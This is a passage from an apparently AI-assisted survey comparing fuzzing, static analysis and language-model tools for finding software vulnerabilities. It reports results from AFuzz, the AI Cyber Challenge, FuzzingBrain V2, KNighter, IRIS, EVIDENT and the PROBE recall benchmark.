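5. If the program crashed, froze or set off a sanitizer, the fuzzer saves the input as a witness.

Step 4 makes the search far more efficient than random guessing. Suppose a file must begin with the letters RIFF. A random four-byte guess is right about once in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, tries. If the program checks one letter at a time, the fuzzer can keep an input that has the R and build on it, so it needs only about 4 × 256, or roughly 1,000, guesses at those four bytes. If the program checks all four letters in a single comparison, a partly correct guess reaches no new branch, and the fuzzer loses this advantage.

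### What the coverage figure measures

*Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) lists four ways to count how much of a program a fuzzer has executed: by functions, lines, branches, or regions (stretches of code with one entry and one exit). None of them counts the values that the code handled, as this example in C shows:

```c
int count[60];                  /* positions 0 to 59 */

void record(unsigned second) {
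    if (second > 60) return;    /* a leap second is number 60 */
    count[second]++;
}
```

The inputs 30 and 99 together execute every line and take both branches, so they reach 100% coverage without triggering the bug. Only 60 triggers it, because 60 passes the check but the array has no position 60. A fuzzer could execute the last line millions of times with other values, and nothing in its counters would steer it toward 60 rather than 59.

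In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without detecting the vulnerability, according to Anthropic (reported in PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Coverage is still useful, since a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code it never runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research by Böhme and colleagues in which fuzzers found more bugs as they reached more code.

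### Why fuzzing slows down

Fuzzers find the easy bugs first. If 1 in p random inputs triggers a bug, a fuzzer needs p tries on average to find it. If a program has one bug that 1 input in 1,000 triggers, another that 1 in 10,000 triggers, and so on, each further bug takes ten times as many tries as the one before. Finding one more bug in the same time therefore takes ten times as many machines.

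Böhme and Falk observed a pattern like this in real fuzzing and in 2020 proposed a law that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. *UltraFuzz* (2020) questions the law because its machines, which share their work, sped up the search by a factor greater than the number of machines. Coverage also grows more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time.

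In *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019), most bugs appeared soon after a new test driver started running. The fuzzer stopped whenever it found a bug, so easy bugs could hide harder ones.

How much fuzzing can still find in a program depends on how much the program has already been fuzzed. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs after three days with each of two fuzzers. The researchers didn't test programs in OSS-Fuzz because they thought a few more days of fuzzing were very unlikely to reveal anything new.

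### AFuzz, which starts from past bugs

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, describe AFuzz, a system that borrows the idea of seeds but uses reports of past bugs instead of input files. Their main target was V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each past bug goes through four agents:

1. The *analyser* reads the bug report and the fix, and works out the underlying mistake.
2. The *investigator* looks for other places in V8 that may contain the same mistake. For each one it writes a candidate, consisting of a location and a hypothesis about what goes wrong there.
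3. The *scenario analyser* writes test code and runs it. It revises the test until V8 crashes, fails an internal check or breaks the JavaScript standard, or until it gives up.
4. The *validator* runs the successful tests again and checks that they don't depend on settings that switch off V8's protections.

A V8 compiler once had a bug because it stored a count in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler. The test for the old bug was written in JavaScript, but the test for the new one needed WebAssembly, a different language, so a fuzzer that randomly changed the old test would have had almost no chance of producing the new one.

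Using Claude Opus 4.6, AFuzz worked through about 750 past bugs in roughly a month. It found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people or tools had already reported. V8's developers have fixed 28 and confirmed two more, and Google paid $35,000 in rewards for four of the 40. AFuzz found 19 more bugs, including one duplicate, when Park and Yun used V8's past bugs to search the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari.

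### The two methods side by side

| | Coverage-guided fuzzing | A model that lists flaws and tests them |
|---|---|---|
| Where candidates come from | Random changes to inputs, which produce a witness with no earlier suspicion | Reading code, documentation or past bugs |
| What it can recognise as wrong | Whatever the oracle detects, usually crashes and memory errors | Also wrong results and missing permission checks, if the model can work out what should happen |
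| Cost of one attempt | Often a few milliseconds of computing or less | Often minutes or hours, and several dollars |
| Repeatability | A saved input usually fails again, but a new search may miss the bug | The same |
| What a search without findings tells you | Something about the code it executed, for the kinds of failure it can detect | Little, unless someone has measured how often the search succeeds |

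At its highest effort setting, AFuzz spent an average of $28 and over two hours on each past bug. It found nine bugs from 100 past bugs, at about $316 per bug found. A single agent that did all four jobs found eight, at about $149 each.

Park and Yun also measured repeatability by running the system five more times on each of 21 past bugs that had led some version of it to a new bug. The most reliable version found the new bug again in only 32 of 105 runs (30%), and for six of the 21 past bugs it never did. One unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that a bug isn't there. Fuzzing also depends on chance, but it is cheap enough to run continuously for years.

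A fuzzer's coverage is easy to measure because a program has a fixed number of branches, and a counter can record which ones have run. The closest equivalent for a model is a log of the lines it has opened, but that doesn't show which possible failures it checked for at each line. AFuzz also records these hypotheses. When a new candidate is within 20 lines of an earlier one, a small model judges whether the two hypotheses are the same, and AFuzz skips repeats. This gives a count of the hypotheses tried but not a percentage, because nobody can list every way that a piece of code might be wrong. If most new candidates are repeats, continuing the search will probably add few new hypotheses, but the code may still have bugs.

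*SWE-Test* (2026) gets around this by scoring AI agents the way a fuzzer is scored, by whether they reach particular code. It uses fuzzing to pick out branches deep inside real programs, then asks an agent for an input that reaches a given branch. Each answer is clearly right or wrong, but the test measures how well agents reach code, not how well they notice errors in it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

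The best evidence on the same targets comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real C and Java projects for planted vulnerabilities and tried to repair them without human help. Each team had about 143 hours, $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists had found another 83 in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

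Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws. They ran it on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per test driver and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs found it. The fuzzer found 34, and the AI systems found 22 that it missed. Combining these results with DARPA's total gives the following breakdown.

| | Found by at least one team | Missed by every team |
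|---|---|---|
| Found by plain fuzzing | 32 | 2 |
| Missed by plain fuzzing | 22 | 7 |

The top row is weak evidence of what a model can find by reading, because every team's system also ran a fuzzer. The 22 in the bottom row are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of them to language models, which could, for example, write valid spreadsheet files or work out what text would satisfy a complicated pattern. For 15 of the 22, the teams also knew which recent code change to examine, a hint the plain fuzzer could not use.

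Plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs needed more structured inputs and came with poorer seeds. Many of their flaws also made the program freeze or run out of memory, which is hard for fuzzers to handle.

The fuzzer used 8,906 processor hours, which would cost about $445 at an assumed price of five cents an hour, while the teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. But the teams' systems also had to write repairs and search many drivers that led to no planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the fuzzer only the drivers that could reach a planted flaw.

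Many of the AI systems' failures had ordinary causes. Some systems stopped working partway through the final, and others couldn't build the larger programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

### FuzzingBrain V2

One of the finalist teams has since built a system that joins the two methods more closely. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, describe how it works:

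1. A model reads the test driver and divides the code that the driver can reach by feature, such as reading one part of an image file.
2. Another model examines the functions one at a time and records each suspicion, with its location and the kind of error expected.
3. A third model checks the suspicions and is told to reject one only if it is certain that it's wrong.
4. For each remaining suspicion, a model writes a short program that generates inputs meant to trigger the bug. If an input fails to do so, a fuzzer starts mutating it while the model prepares its next attempt.
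5. A second fuzzer runs in the background throughout. Its seeds come from a model, and some of them target suspicions that step 3 rejected.

Sheng and colleagues tested the system on the competition's 40 C flaws. The table compares it with the other results on the same flaws.

| System | Flaws found, of 40 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Received the right driver and sanitizer |
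| Plain fuzzing | 30 | Received only drivers that could reach a flaw |
| Team Atlanta, the competition's winner | 29 | Had to search all the drivers |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | Received the right driver and sanitizer, and up to two hours of human guidance per flaw |
| FuzzingBrain's competition entry | 14 | Had to search all the drivers |

The fairest comparison is between FuzzingBrain V2 and plain fuzzing, since both had help choosing the driver. The AI system found six more flaws, and its language models cost $1,786. FuzzingBrain V2 had newer models than the competition teams, and its developers already knew the competition when they built it.

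Two of the 36 were flaws that neither the plain fuzzer nor any team in the final had found. For one of them, the model had to find an encryption key in the source code and encrypt its input correctly, which random mutation would practically never do. However, plain fuzzing found at least three of the four flaws that FuzzingBrain V2 missed. One of these makes the program crash only on its second run.

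Sheng and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. It still found 35 flaws without the background fuzzer, though it took longer, but only 19 without the fuzzer that tests suspicions. The 19 understates what fuzzing can find, because the plain fuzzer found 30 flaws with more time and computing power.

The paper reports 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 live projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of them and fixed 23. But the paper's abstract reports 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed.

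Many other systems use a model only to prepare the fuzzer, which then does the search. Nie and colleagues found in their survey of security agents that models mostly write test drivers and seeds. A better model can help here too. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the model in FuzzAgent with a newer one, the fuzzer reached 18% more branches across 20 libraries.

### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called NOVA that reads a project's code, lists possible vulnerabilities and writes a witness for each. A separate stage runs each witness in a clean environment. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that NOVA scanned 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 findings. By comparison, OSS-Fuzz helped find and fix just over 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first seven years.

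Only 1,121 of the findings (8%) belong to the categories that Zou considers suited to fuzzing, such as memory errors and denial of service. The rest include flaws that usually don't cause a crash, such as missing permission checks and ways to make a program open files it shouldn't.

The company validated these results itself. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that it did not name any affected project, publish any CVE identifiers or say when it had reported the flaws to maintainers. Outsiders therefore can't check the precision of the findings, and the count isn't directly comparable with OSS-Fuzz's, which includes only fixed vulnerabilities.

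The 8% also depends heavily on which projects NOVA scanned. About 98% were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages that prevent most memory errors. Only 39 were in C or C++, where Zou found that memory and resource errors dominate. NOVA would probably have reported a much larger share of bugs suited to fuzzing if it had scanned mostly C libraries.

The figure also doesn't show that fuzzers had missed the other 92%. Most of the projects were small, with under 10,000 lines of code, and Zou doesn't say how many had ever been fuzzed. Fuzzers can also detect some of these flaws if they have a suitable oracle. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge included flaws that let an attacker open forbidden files or run commands, and its Java fuzzers had sanitizers meant to catch some of them.

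### Bugs that survived fuzzing

Companies often cite an old bug in a heavily fuzzed program, usually FFmpeg, as evidence that AI is better than fuzzing. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes two years of continuous fuzzing of FFmpeg by Google, eventually with 2,000 processor cores. The bug that Mythos found was already in the code then. In July 2026, researchers using AI reported another 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, according to InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026).

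These cases prove that fuzzing missed some bugs that AI can find. They don't show which method finds more, because fuzzing went first. If a program has 100 bugs and each method finds a random 60% of whatever bugs are present, whichever runs first finds 60, and the other then finds 24 of the remaining 40. AI run after fuzzing would therefore find 24 bugs that fuzzing missed, even though the two methods are equally effective.

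A fair test would give AI review and fuzzing the same budget and the same program, one that nobody had searched for flaws before. No published study seems to have done this.

Two sources give some evidence of what AI misses. The security company depthfirst reports finding 21 more vulnerabilities in FFmpeg after two AI systems, Mythos and Google's Big Sleep, had searched it. Those systems must have missed these flaws, unless their owners had found some and not yet disclosed them. Unit 42 compared several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities but missed at least 93 that the least productive one found.

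"Fuzzing missed it" can also mean that no fuzzer had been set up to test the buggy code. FuzzingBrain V2 found a memory error in a Unicode library that OSS-Fuzz already covered. The existing test driver called only the standard version of a function, and the bug was in another version. After the AI system wrote a driver for that version, it confirmed the bug within 12 minutes.

Credit for a discovery can be just as hard to assign. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a report on a memory error in an audio decoder, lists Mythos as the discoverer but describes the input that triggers the error as fuzzer-generated.

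Fuzzers also still find bugs in code they have searched for years. Three of AFuzz's 40 bugs were duplicates, and V8's own fuzzers had found one of them the day before Park and Yun reported it.

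## Comparison with static analysis

Static analysis doesn't run the code, so it can account for inputs that no fuzzer has generated. Some tools look for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, while others try to prove that a certain kind of error cannot happen.

### Two ways to analyse a short function

This function in C looks up a price in a list of ten:

```c
int price[10];                  /* positions 0 to 9 */

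int lookup(int i) {             /* i comes from a web request */
    if (i > 9) return -1;
    return price[i];
}
```

It rejects positions above 9 but not below 0, so a request for position −1 reads memory outside the array.

The simplest rules match patterns in the code, such as any call to a function that programmers often misuse. *Taint tracking* follows data instead. A rule lists the places where untrusted data enters the program (sources) and the operations where it could do harm (sinks). The tool marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and calls, and warns if it reaches a sink. Here the web request is the source and the array access is the sink.

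The rule also has to define which checks make the data safe. If it accepts any comparison with an upper limit, the tool will miss this bug, but if it accepts no checks, the tool will keep warning about the function after someone has fixed it.

*Abstract interpretation* calculates with sets of possible values. A simple version keeps a range for each variable:

1. On entry, `i` can be any 32-bit whole number, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.
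2. After the check, `i` is between −2,147,483,648 and 9.
3. The array has only positions 0 to 9, so the analyser can't rule out an invalid access and raises an alarm.

If a programmer changes the check to `i < 0 || i > 9`, the range in step 2 becomes 0 to 9. The analyser has then proved the access is safe for all 4.3 billion inputs without trying any of them.

### What "sound" promises

An analyser is *sound* if it raises an alarm whenever any execution could cause an error of the kind it checks for. If a sound analyser raises no alarm, no error of that kind can happen, whereas a fuzzer can find nothing and still have missed one.

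To keep this promise, the analyser has to allow for every execution it can't rule out, including some that are impossible. Suppose the corrected function ended like this:

```c
    int j = 9 - i;
    return price[i + j];
```

The position `i + j` is always 9, so the access is safe. But an analyser that keeps a separate range for each variable records only that `i` and `j` are each between 0 and 9, so it calculates that their sum is between 0 and 18 and raises a false alarm. A more precise analyser could track how `i` and `j` are related, which takes more computing time. No sound analyser that always finishes can avoid every false alarm, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever reaches an error.

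The guarantee applies only to the analyser's model of the program. If someone tells the analyser that `i` is never negative, it will "prove" that the original, faulty function is safe.

Popular tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep are not sound, but they also raise false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a Java program that stores untrusted text in a table under one key, then retrieves a harmless constant from another key and uses that constant in a system command. Both tools warn that an attacker could control the command, because they track whether untrusted text enters the table but not which key it is under.

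That program belongs to the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 97% of the vulnerable programs and 68% of the safe ones. Comparing several tools would not have removed most of these false alarms, because CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged at least 710 of the same 1,325 safe programs.

### Running the same search five times

A static analyser applies each rule everywhere it fits and gives the same results every time. A model can flag possible flaws that no rule describes, but it may report four instances of a mistake and miss the fifth, and its findings can change from run to run.

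*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by having Claude models search ten small JavaScript projects for flaws. Each of five combinations of model and effort setting was run five times per project. The reference set is 44 findings from Snyk Code, a static analyser sold by the researchers' employer, Snyk. Recall therefore measures only how many of Snyk Code's findings the models also reported, and Snyk Code itself scores 100% by definition. The scoring is also lenient, since a model gets credit for naming the right kind of flaw even if it gives the wrong location.

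| Model and effort | Agreement with Snyk Code (recall) | Matching findings that appeared in all five runs | Other findings | – in only one run | – in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 68.0% | 25 of 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 68.2% | 25 of 26 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 71.4% | 26 of 35 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 80.9% | 29 of 36 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
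| Sonnet 4.6, high | 81.3% | 29 of 36 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk Code's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one. A developer who runs the search once will therefore see a partly random selection of these other findings.

A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the function only prints the query. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw in code that does run the query. Snyk Code had missed this one, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. They did not judge every extra finding, so nobody knows how many of the 80 that appeared in only one run are real.

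The largest project was a to-do list application with file attachments. Opus 4.6 at high effort gave consistent results in all five runs, but it found only one of three places where the application fails to limit its use of resources, and none of the places where Snyk Code flagged that an attacker might reach files outside the upload folder. Tal and colleagues think the model reported a few examples and left out the rest. That could explain the missing resource problems, but the model reported none of the file problems, so it may never have identified them. Some of the file problems may also be false alarms, because the paper doesn't show that a user can control the file names involved.

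### 265 known vulnerabilities in real projects

A comparison is fairer when the reference set doesn't come from one of the tools being compared. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 known vulnerabilities in real software, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. It tested static analysers, general coding agents, and specialised systems in which a model performs predefined tasks within a fixed procedure. The table shows most of the tools, with the newest model tested for each.

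| Tool | Type | C and C++: found, of 110 | C and C++: warnings | Java: found, of 155 | Java: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | General agent | 66 | 163 | 99 | 192 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | General agent | 65 | 244 | 127 | 382 |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 2 | 78 | – | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | – | – | 33 of 105 | 443 |
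| CodeQL | Static analyser | 15 | 1,131 | 22 | 221 |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 0 | 2 | 7 of 105 | 2,172 |
| SpotBugs | Static analyser | – | – | 23 | 950 |

On C and C++, the two general agents had an average recall of 59.55% and a precision of 32.19%. The true precision may be higher because the reference set, like PROBE's, is incomplete. The recall may be inflated because the vulnerabilities were public and the models may have seen descriptions or fixes in training, although the researchers found no sign of this in the agents' logs. The prompts also defined the kind of flaw to look for, which may partly explain why recall was so much higher than the 20.8% achieved by the best run on PROBE.

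Most of the agents' misses on C and C++ (40 of Codex's 44 and 40 of Claude Code's 45) happened because the agent either did not recognise what a project-specific function does, or knew the function but never examined the place where the project misuses it. In a Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, for example, a function named `nlmsg_new` reserves memory for a message, and an early return skips the step that releases it. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one. The agents' misses tended to be in larger files.

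Li and colleagues then gave four of the tools a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. CodeQL found 28, up from 3, and RepoAudit found 24, up from 0. Codex improved from 34 to 45 and Claude Code from 40 to 48. More than half of CodeQL's original misses therefore came from missing facts about the project. Many of the others happened because its rules are based on the assumption that other code will release memory once the program stores its address in a larger object.

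The researchers also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 20% were false, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 79% were false. Of the sampled CodeQL warnings, 85% were false. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about one multimedia program, mostly because it lacked the information that certain functions there never return an empty result. Codex judged which warnings, including its own, were false. But the researchers checked up to ten verdicts per tool and project by hand, probably including all those on Codex's own warnings, and 94% of the verdicts they checked were right.

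Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and took 15 minutes. CodeQL took 21 minutes and used no language model.

### KNighter: a model writes the rules

Having a model read all 30 million lines of the Linux kernel is expensive, but a rule can scan them cheaply. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, have a model turn each past fix into a rule:

1. The model reads the fix and describes the underlying mistake.
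2. It plans and writes a rule for the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool that follows the possible paths through C code.
3. KNighter runs the rule on the code from before and after the fix. It keeps the rule only if the fixed code produces fewer warnings.
4. The rule scans the whole kernel. If it gives many warnings, a model examines five of them, and if more than one is false, KNighter has the rule revised.

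One fix was to a driver that used the result of `devm_kzalloc` without checking it. This function reserves memory and returns an empty address when none is left. Its name appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel, so asking a model about every use would be expensive. KNighter's rule found three new bugs of this kind. At first it gave false alarms because it did not recognise `if (unlikely(!pmx))` as a check for an empty address, but KNighter corrected this automatically.

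KNighter used o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, to produce working rules from 39 of 61 bug fixes, at about $0.24 per fix. A model then filtered the warnings from the better rules, and 61 of the 90 that remained were real bugs. These rules and others made from 100 more fixes found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them.

In the test on known vulnerabilities, however, KNighter found none of the 110 in C and C++. The rules in that test came from only 18 fixes, and 97 of the misses involved functions the rules did not cover or places they did not examine. Each rule describes one mistake narrowly, which keeps false alarms down but means KNighter needs many fixes to cover a wide range of flaws. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025), which describes another system that generates rules, also notes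 that models struggle to write Clang rules for bugs that span several functions.

### IRIS: a model supplies the missing facts

CodeQL can follow untrusted data only if its rules specify where the data enters (sources) and which calls are dangerous (sinks). IRIS, described in *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), uses a model to identify possible sources and sinks among the functions in a project. It adds them to ready-made CodeQL rules, and a model then reviews the warnings. Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL alone found 27.

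The later comparison by Li and colleagues gave a similar result. Of the 105 Java flaws that IRIS can look for, it found 33 with GPT-5.4 and 43 with the older GPT-4, while CodeQL found 17. But IRIS raises false alarms when it gets facts about the code wrong. For example, it labelled `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a dangerous call. On the current Java projects, 98% of its sampled warnings were false with GPT-4 and 79% with GPT-5.4.

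Better lists of sources and sinks help only with flaws that involve the movement of data. They don't help find places where a program uses memory it has already released, for example. According to *ARQ* (2026), finding most kinds of vulnerability in C and C++ requires reasoning about how long memory stays valid or which variables refer to the same memory.

*Less Is More* (2026) contrasts IRIS, whose model never writes rules itself, with QLCoder, in which an agent writes complete CodeQL rules. QLCoder's developers found that the agent did worse when it could compile and run its rules without limits, because it did so too often.

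### Filtering out real vulnerabilities

Many systems have a model read a static analyser's warnings and discard the false ones. This is harder than confirming a bug, because a warning is false only if no execution can trigger the error.

Xiong and Zhang tested AI filters for static analysers' warnings on the OWASP Benchmark. Four analysers together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best filter, a coding agent called SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that share to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it reviewed (22%) as false alarms. The share it dismissed depended heavily on the kind of flaw.

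| Kind of vulnerability | Real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text in a database query | 1.1% |
| Untrusted text in a system command | 2.4% |
| Cookie that browsers may send unencrypted | 50.0% |
| Untrusted data stored where the program expects trusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The agent can judge the first two kinds of warning by tracing data through the code. Judging warnings about weak encryption or hashing requires knowing about algorithms and what the program needs to protect, and the agent sometimes dismissed these warnings as mere advice on good practice.

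The researchers also tried the filters on CodeQL warnings from real Java projects. OpenHands, another coding agent, identified 93.3% of the false alarms when running GPT-5, the highest share of any combination of agent and model. Judging by the published percentages, it also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4, it identified 68% of the false alarms and dismissed 2 of 19 real flaws.

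SWE-agent did much better on 50 warnings about C and C++ code. It identified 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 correct warnings. However, at least 12 of the false alarms were about variables that CodeQL wrongly reported as unused, which an agent can check by searching for the name. A single request to the same model identified only 8 of the 22 false alarms, even when it included every file the agent had opened.

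### Leaving the decision to a sound analyser

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, which uses a sound analyser, Frama-C/Eva, to filter warnings. Eva can't analyse the whole Linux kernel precisely enough, so a model writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspicious code, much like a test driver. Eva analyses that program, and EVIDENT discards the warning only if Eva proves that the error can't happen in it.

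The proof doesn't show that the original code is safe if the model's program excludes the inputs that trigger the bug. One Android sound driver rejects 64-bit numbers above 16, then keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the numbers it accepts. The negative number −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17, which makes the driver write past the end of a 16-item array. A model might reasonably assume that the input is between 0 and 16. Eva would then prove that the model's program is safe, even though the driver still has the bug.

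EVIDENT therefore requires numerical inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the model's program doesn't narrow that range later, that Eva reaches the suspicious line, and that the program doesn't skip an earlier step on the way there. If a check fails, the model tries again, and if it can't fix the problem, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. All results in this table are for GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier filter in which the model decides.

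| Filter | False alarms discarded, of 160 | Real bugs discarded, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, with the model choosing input values and no checks on its program | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, with the model making the final decision | 98 | 4 |

When the model saw Eva's results and made the final decision itself, the filter removed fewer false alarms and discarded four real bugs. In three of those four cases, the model was wrong about how C handles integers. With three other models, EVIDENT still discarded no real bugs but removed fewer false alarms, between 78 and 98.

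EVIDENT's checks catch common mistakes in the model's program, but they don't prove that the program preserves every execution that could trigger the bug. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 real bugs, but that result is also consistent with a long-run loss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from the same bug detector. EVIDENT leaves a developer with 98 of the 200 warnings to read. Codex leaves 58, but those include only 22 of the 40 real bugs.

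## What share of the flaws is found

Calculating recall requires a list of all the flaws present. No such list exists for any sizeable real program, because unnoticed bugs leave no record. Every published recall figure is therefore a share of some substitute list and depends heavily on how the researchers made that list.

### Three substitutes for a complete list

Researchers who plant bugs themselves know how many there are and where, and a model is unlikely to have seen those bugs in training. But planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. Mills suggested in 1972 that testers plant errors in a program and assume they will find the same share of the real errors as of the planted ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1984 objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects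 are much easier to find. Measured recall can also depend on how many bugs the researchers plant in each file, as in the test by Pushkar and colleagues.

Known past bugs occurred naturally, but a model may have read about them or their fixes in training. A list of known bugs also includes only those that somebody found, so it favours reviewers who search in similar ways. For example, if fuzzers found most of the bugs on a list, a system good at spotting crashes will score well on it. Researchers often tell the model what kind of flaw to look for, which makes the task easier still.

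A third option is to give the model an old version of a program and check whether it finds the bugs that people fixed later. The model can review the whole project without hints, as it would in practice. But the list of fixed bugs leaves out bugs that nobody noticed and known bugs that maintainers chose not to fix or had no time for.

| Reference set | Researchers | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 365 bugs planted in Python libraries | Jing and colleagues | 42% to 83% |
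| 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects | Li and colleagues | About 60% for each of two general agents |
| 64 vulnerabilities published later, in one C library | Wu and colleagues | 5% to 52% |
| 2,457 bugs fixed later, in 20 projects (PROBE) | Paina and colleagues | 5% to 21% with a scaffold |

The studies used different models, languages and hints, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reference sets.

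The third row comes from *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). Its system, BugStone-E2E, turns past security fixes into rules, and a model then examines the places in a program that match a rule. On an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, it found 33 of the 64 vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex security scaffold found 22, one from Anthropic found 15, and another system found 3. Together the systems found 43. Of the 21 that none of them found, four were in assembly code or a header file that none of the systems could read. The scoring was lenient, since a report counted if it named the right function, even if it described a different problem there.

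### How PROBE's reference set was made

Paina and colleagues built PROBE from bugs that people fixed later. They took 20 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on January 1, 2025, and looked through every change the maintainers made up to July 1, 2026.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect all changes | 13,254 changes |
| Keep those that fix a bug | 4,296 changes |
| Separate the bugs in each change | 4,763 bugs |
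| Keep bugs whose code can be located in the January 2025 version | 3,345 bugs |
| Keep bugs that were already present in that version | 2,501 bugs |
| Merge duplicates | 2,457 bugs |

Language models made many of these decisions, and some were wrong. An AI agent rechecked the whole set and rejected 209 bugs. A researcher rechecked 100 and rejected 12, only six of which the agent had also rejected. The agent and the researcher agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers kept the whole set. If 12% of the reference bugs are invalid, the best recall, measured as 20.8% of the whole set, could be as high as 24% of the valid bugs.

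To score a review, PROBE compares each reported bug with each reference bug from the same project. An ordinary program first discards pairs with little in common in location, wording or code. Gemini 3.5 Flash then decides whether fixing either bug would also fix the other. On a test set of 17,177 pairs with 67 true matches, this method found 65 or 66 of the matches and wrongly accepted at most one pair, so matching errors probably have little effect on the results.

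### What the ten models found

The table shows results with PROBE's full scaffold, which found about ten times as many reference bugs as a single open-ended request. The scaffold has no separate step for checking the flaws it lists, so its recall is the share of reference bugs that it lists. The last column gives the share of 100 sampled reports that a panel of AI judges considered real, excluding those on which the panel reached no verdict.

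| Model and effort | Recall | Precision | Bugs reported | Cost | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | 6,675 | $678 | 95% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8,372 | $164 | 71% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, high | 15.8% | 7.0% | 6,029 | $120 | 89% |
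| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 11.0% | 6.9% | 4,204 | $655 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 9.8% | 6.4% | 3,867 | $493 | 73% |
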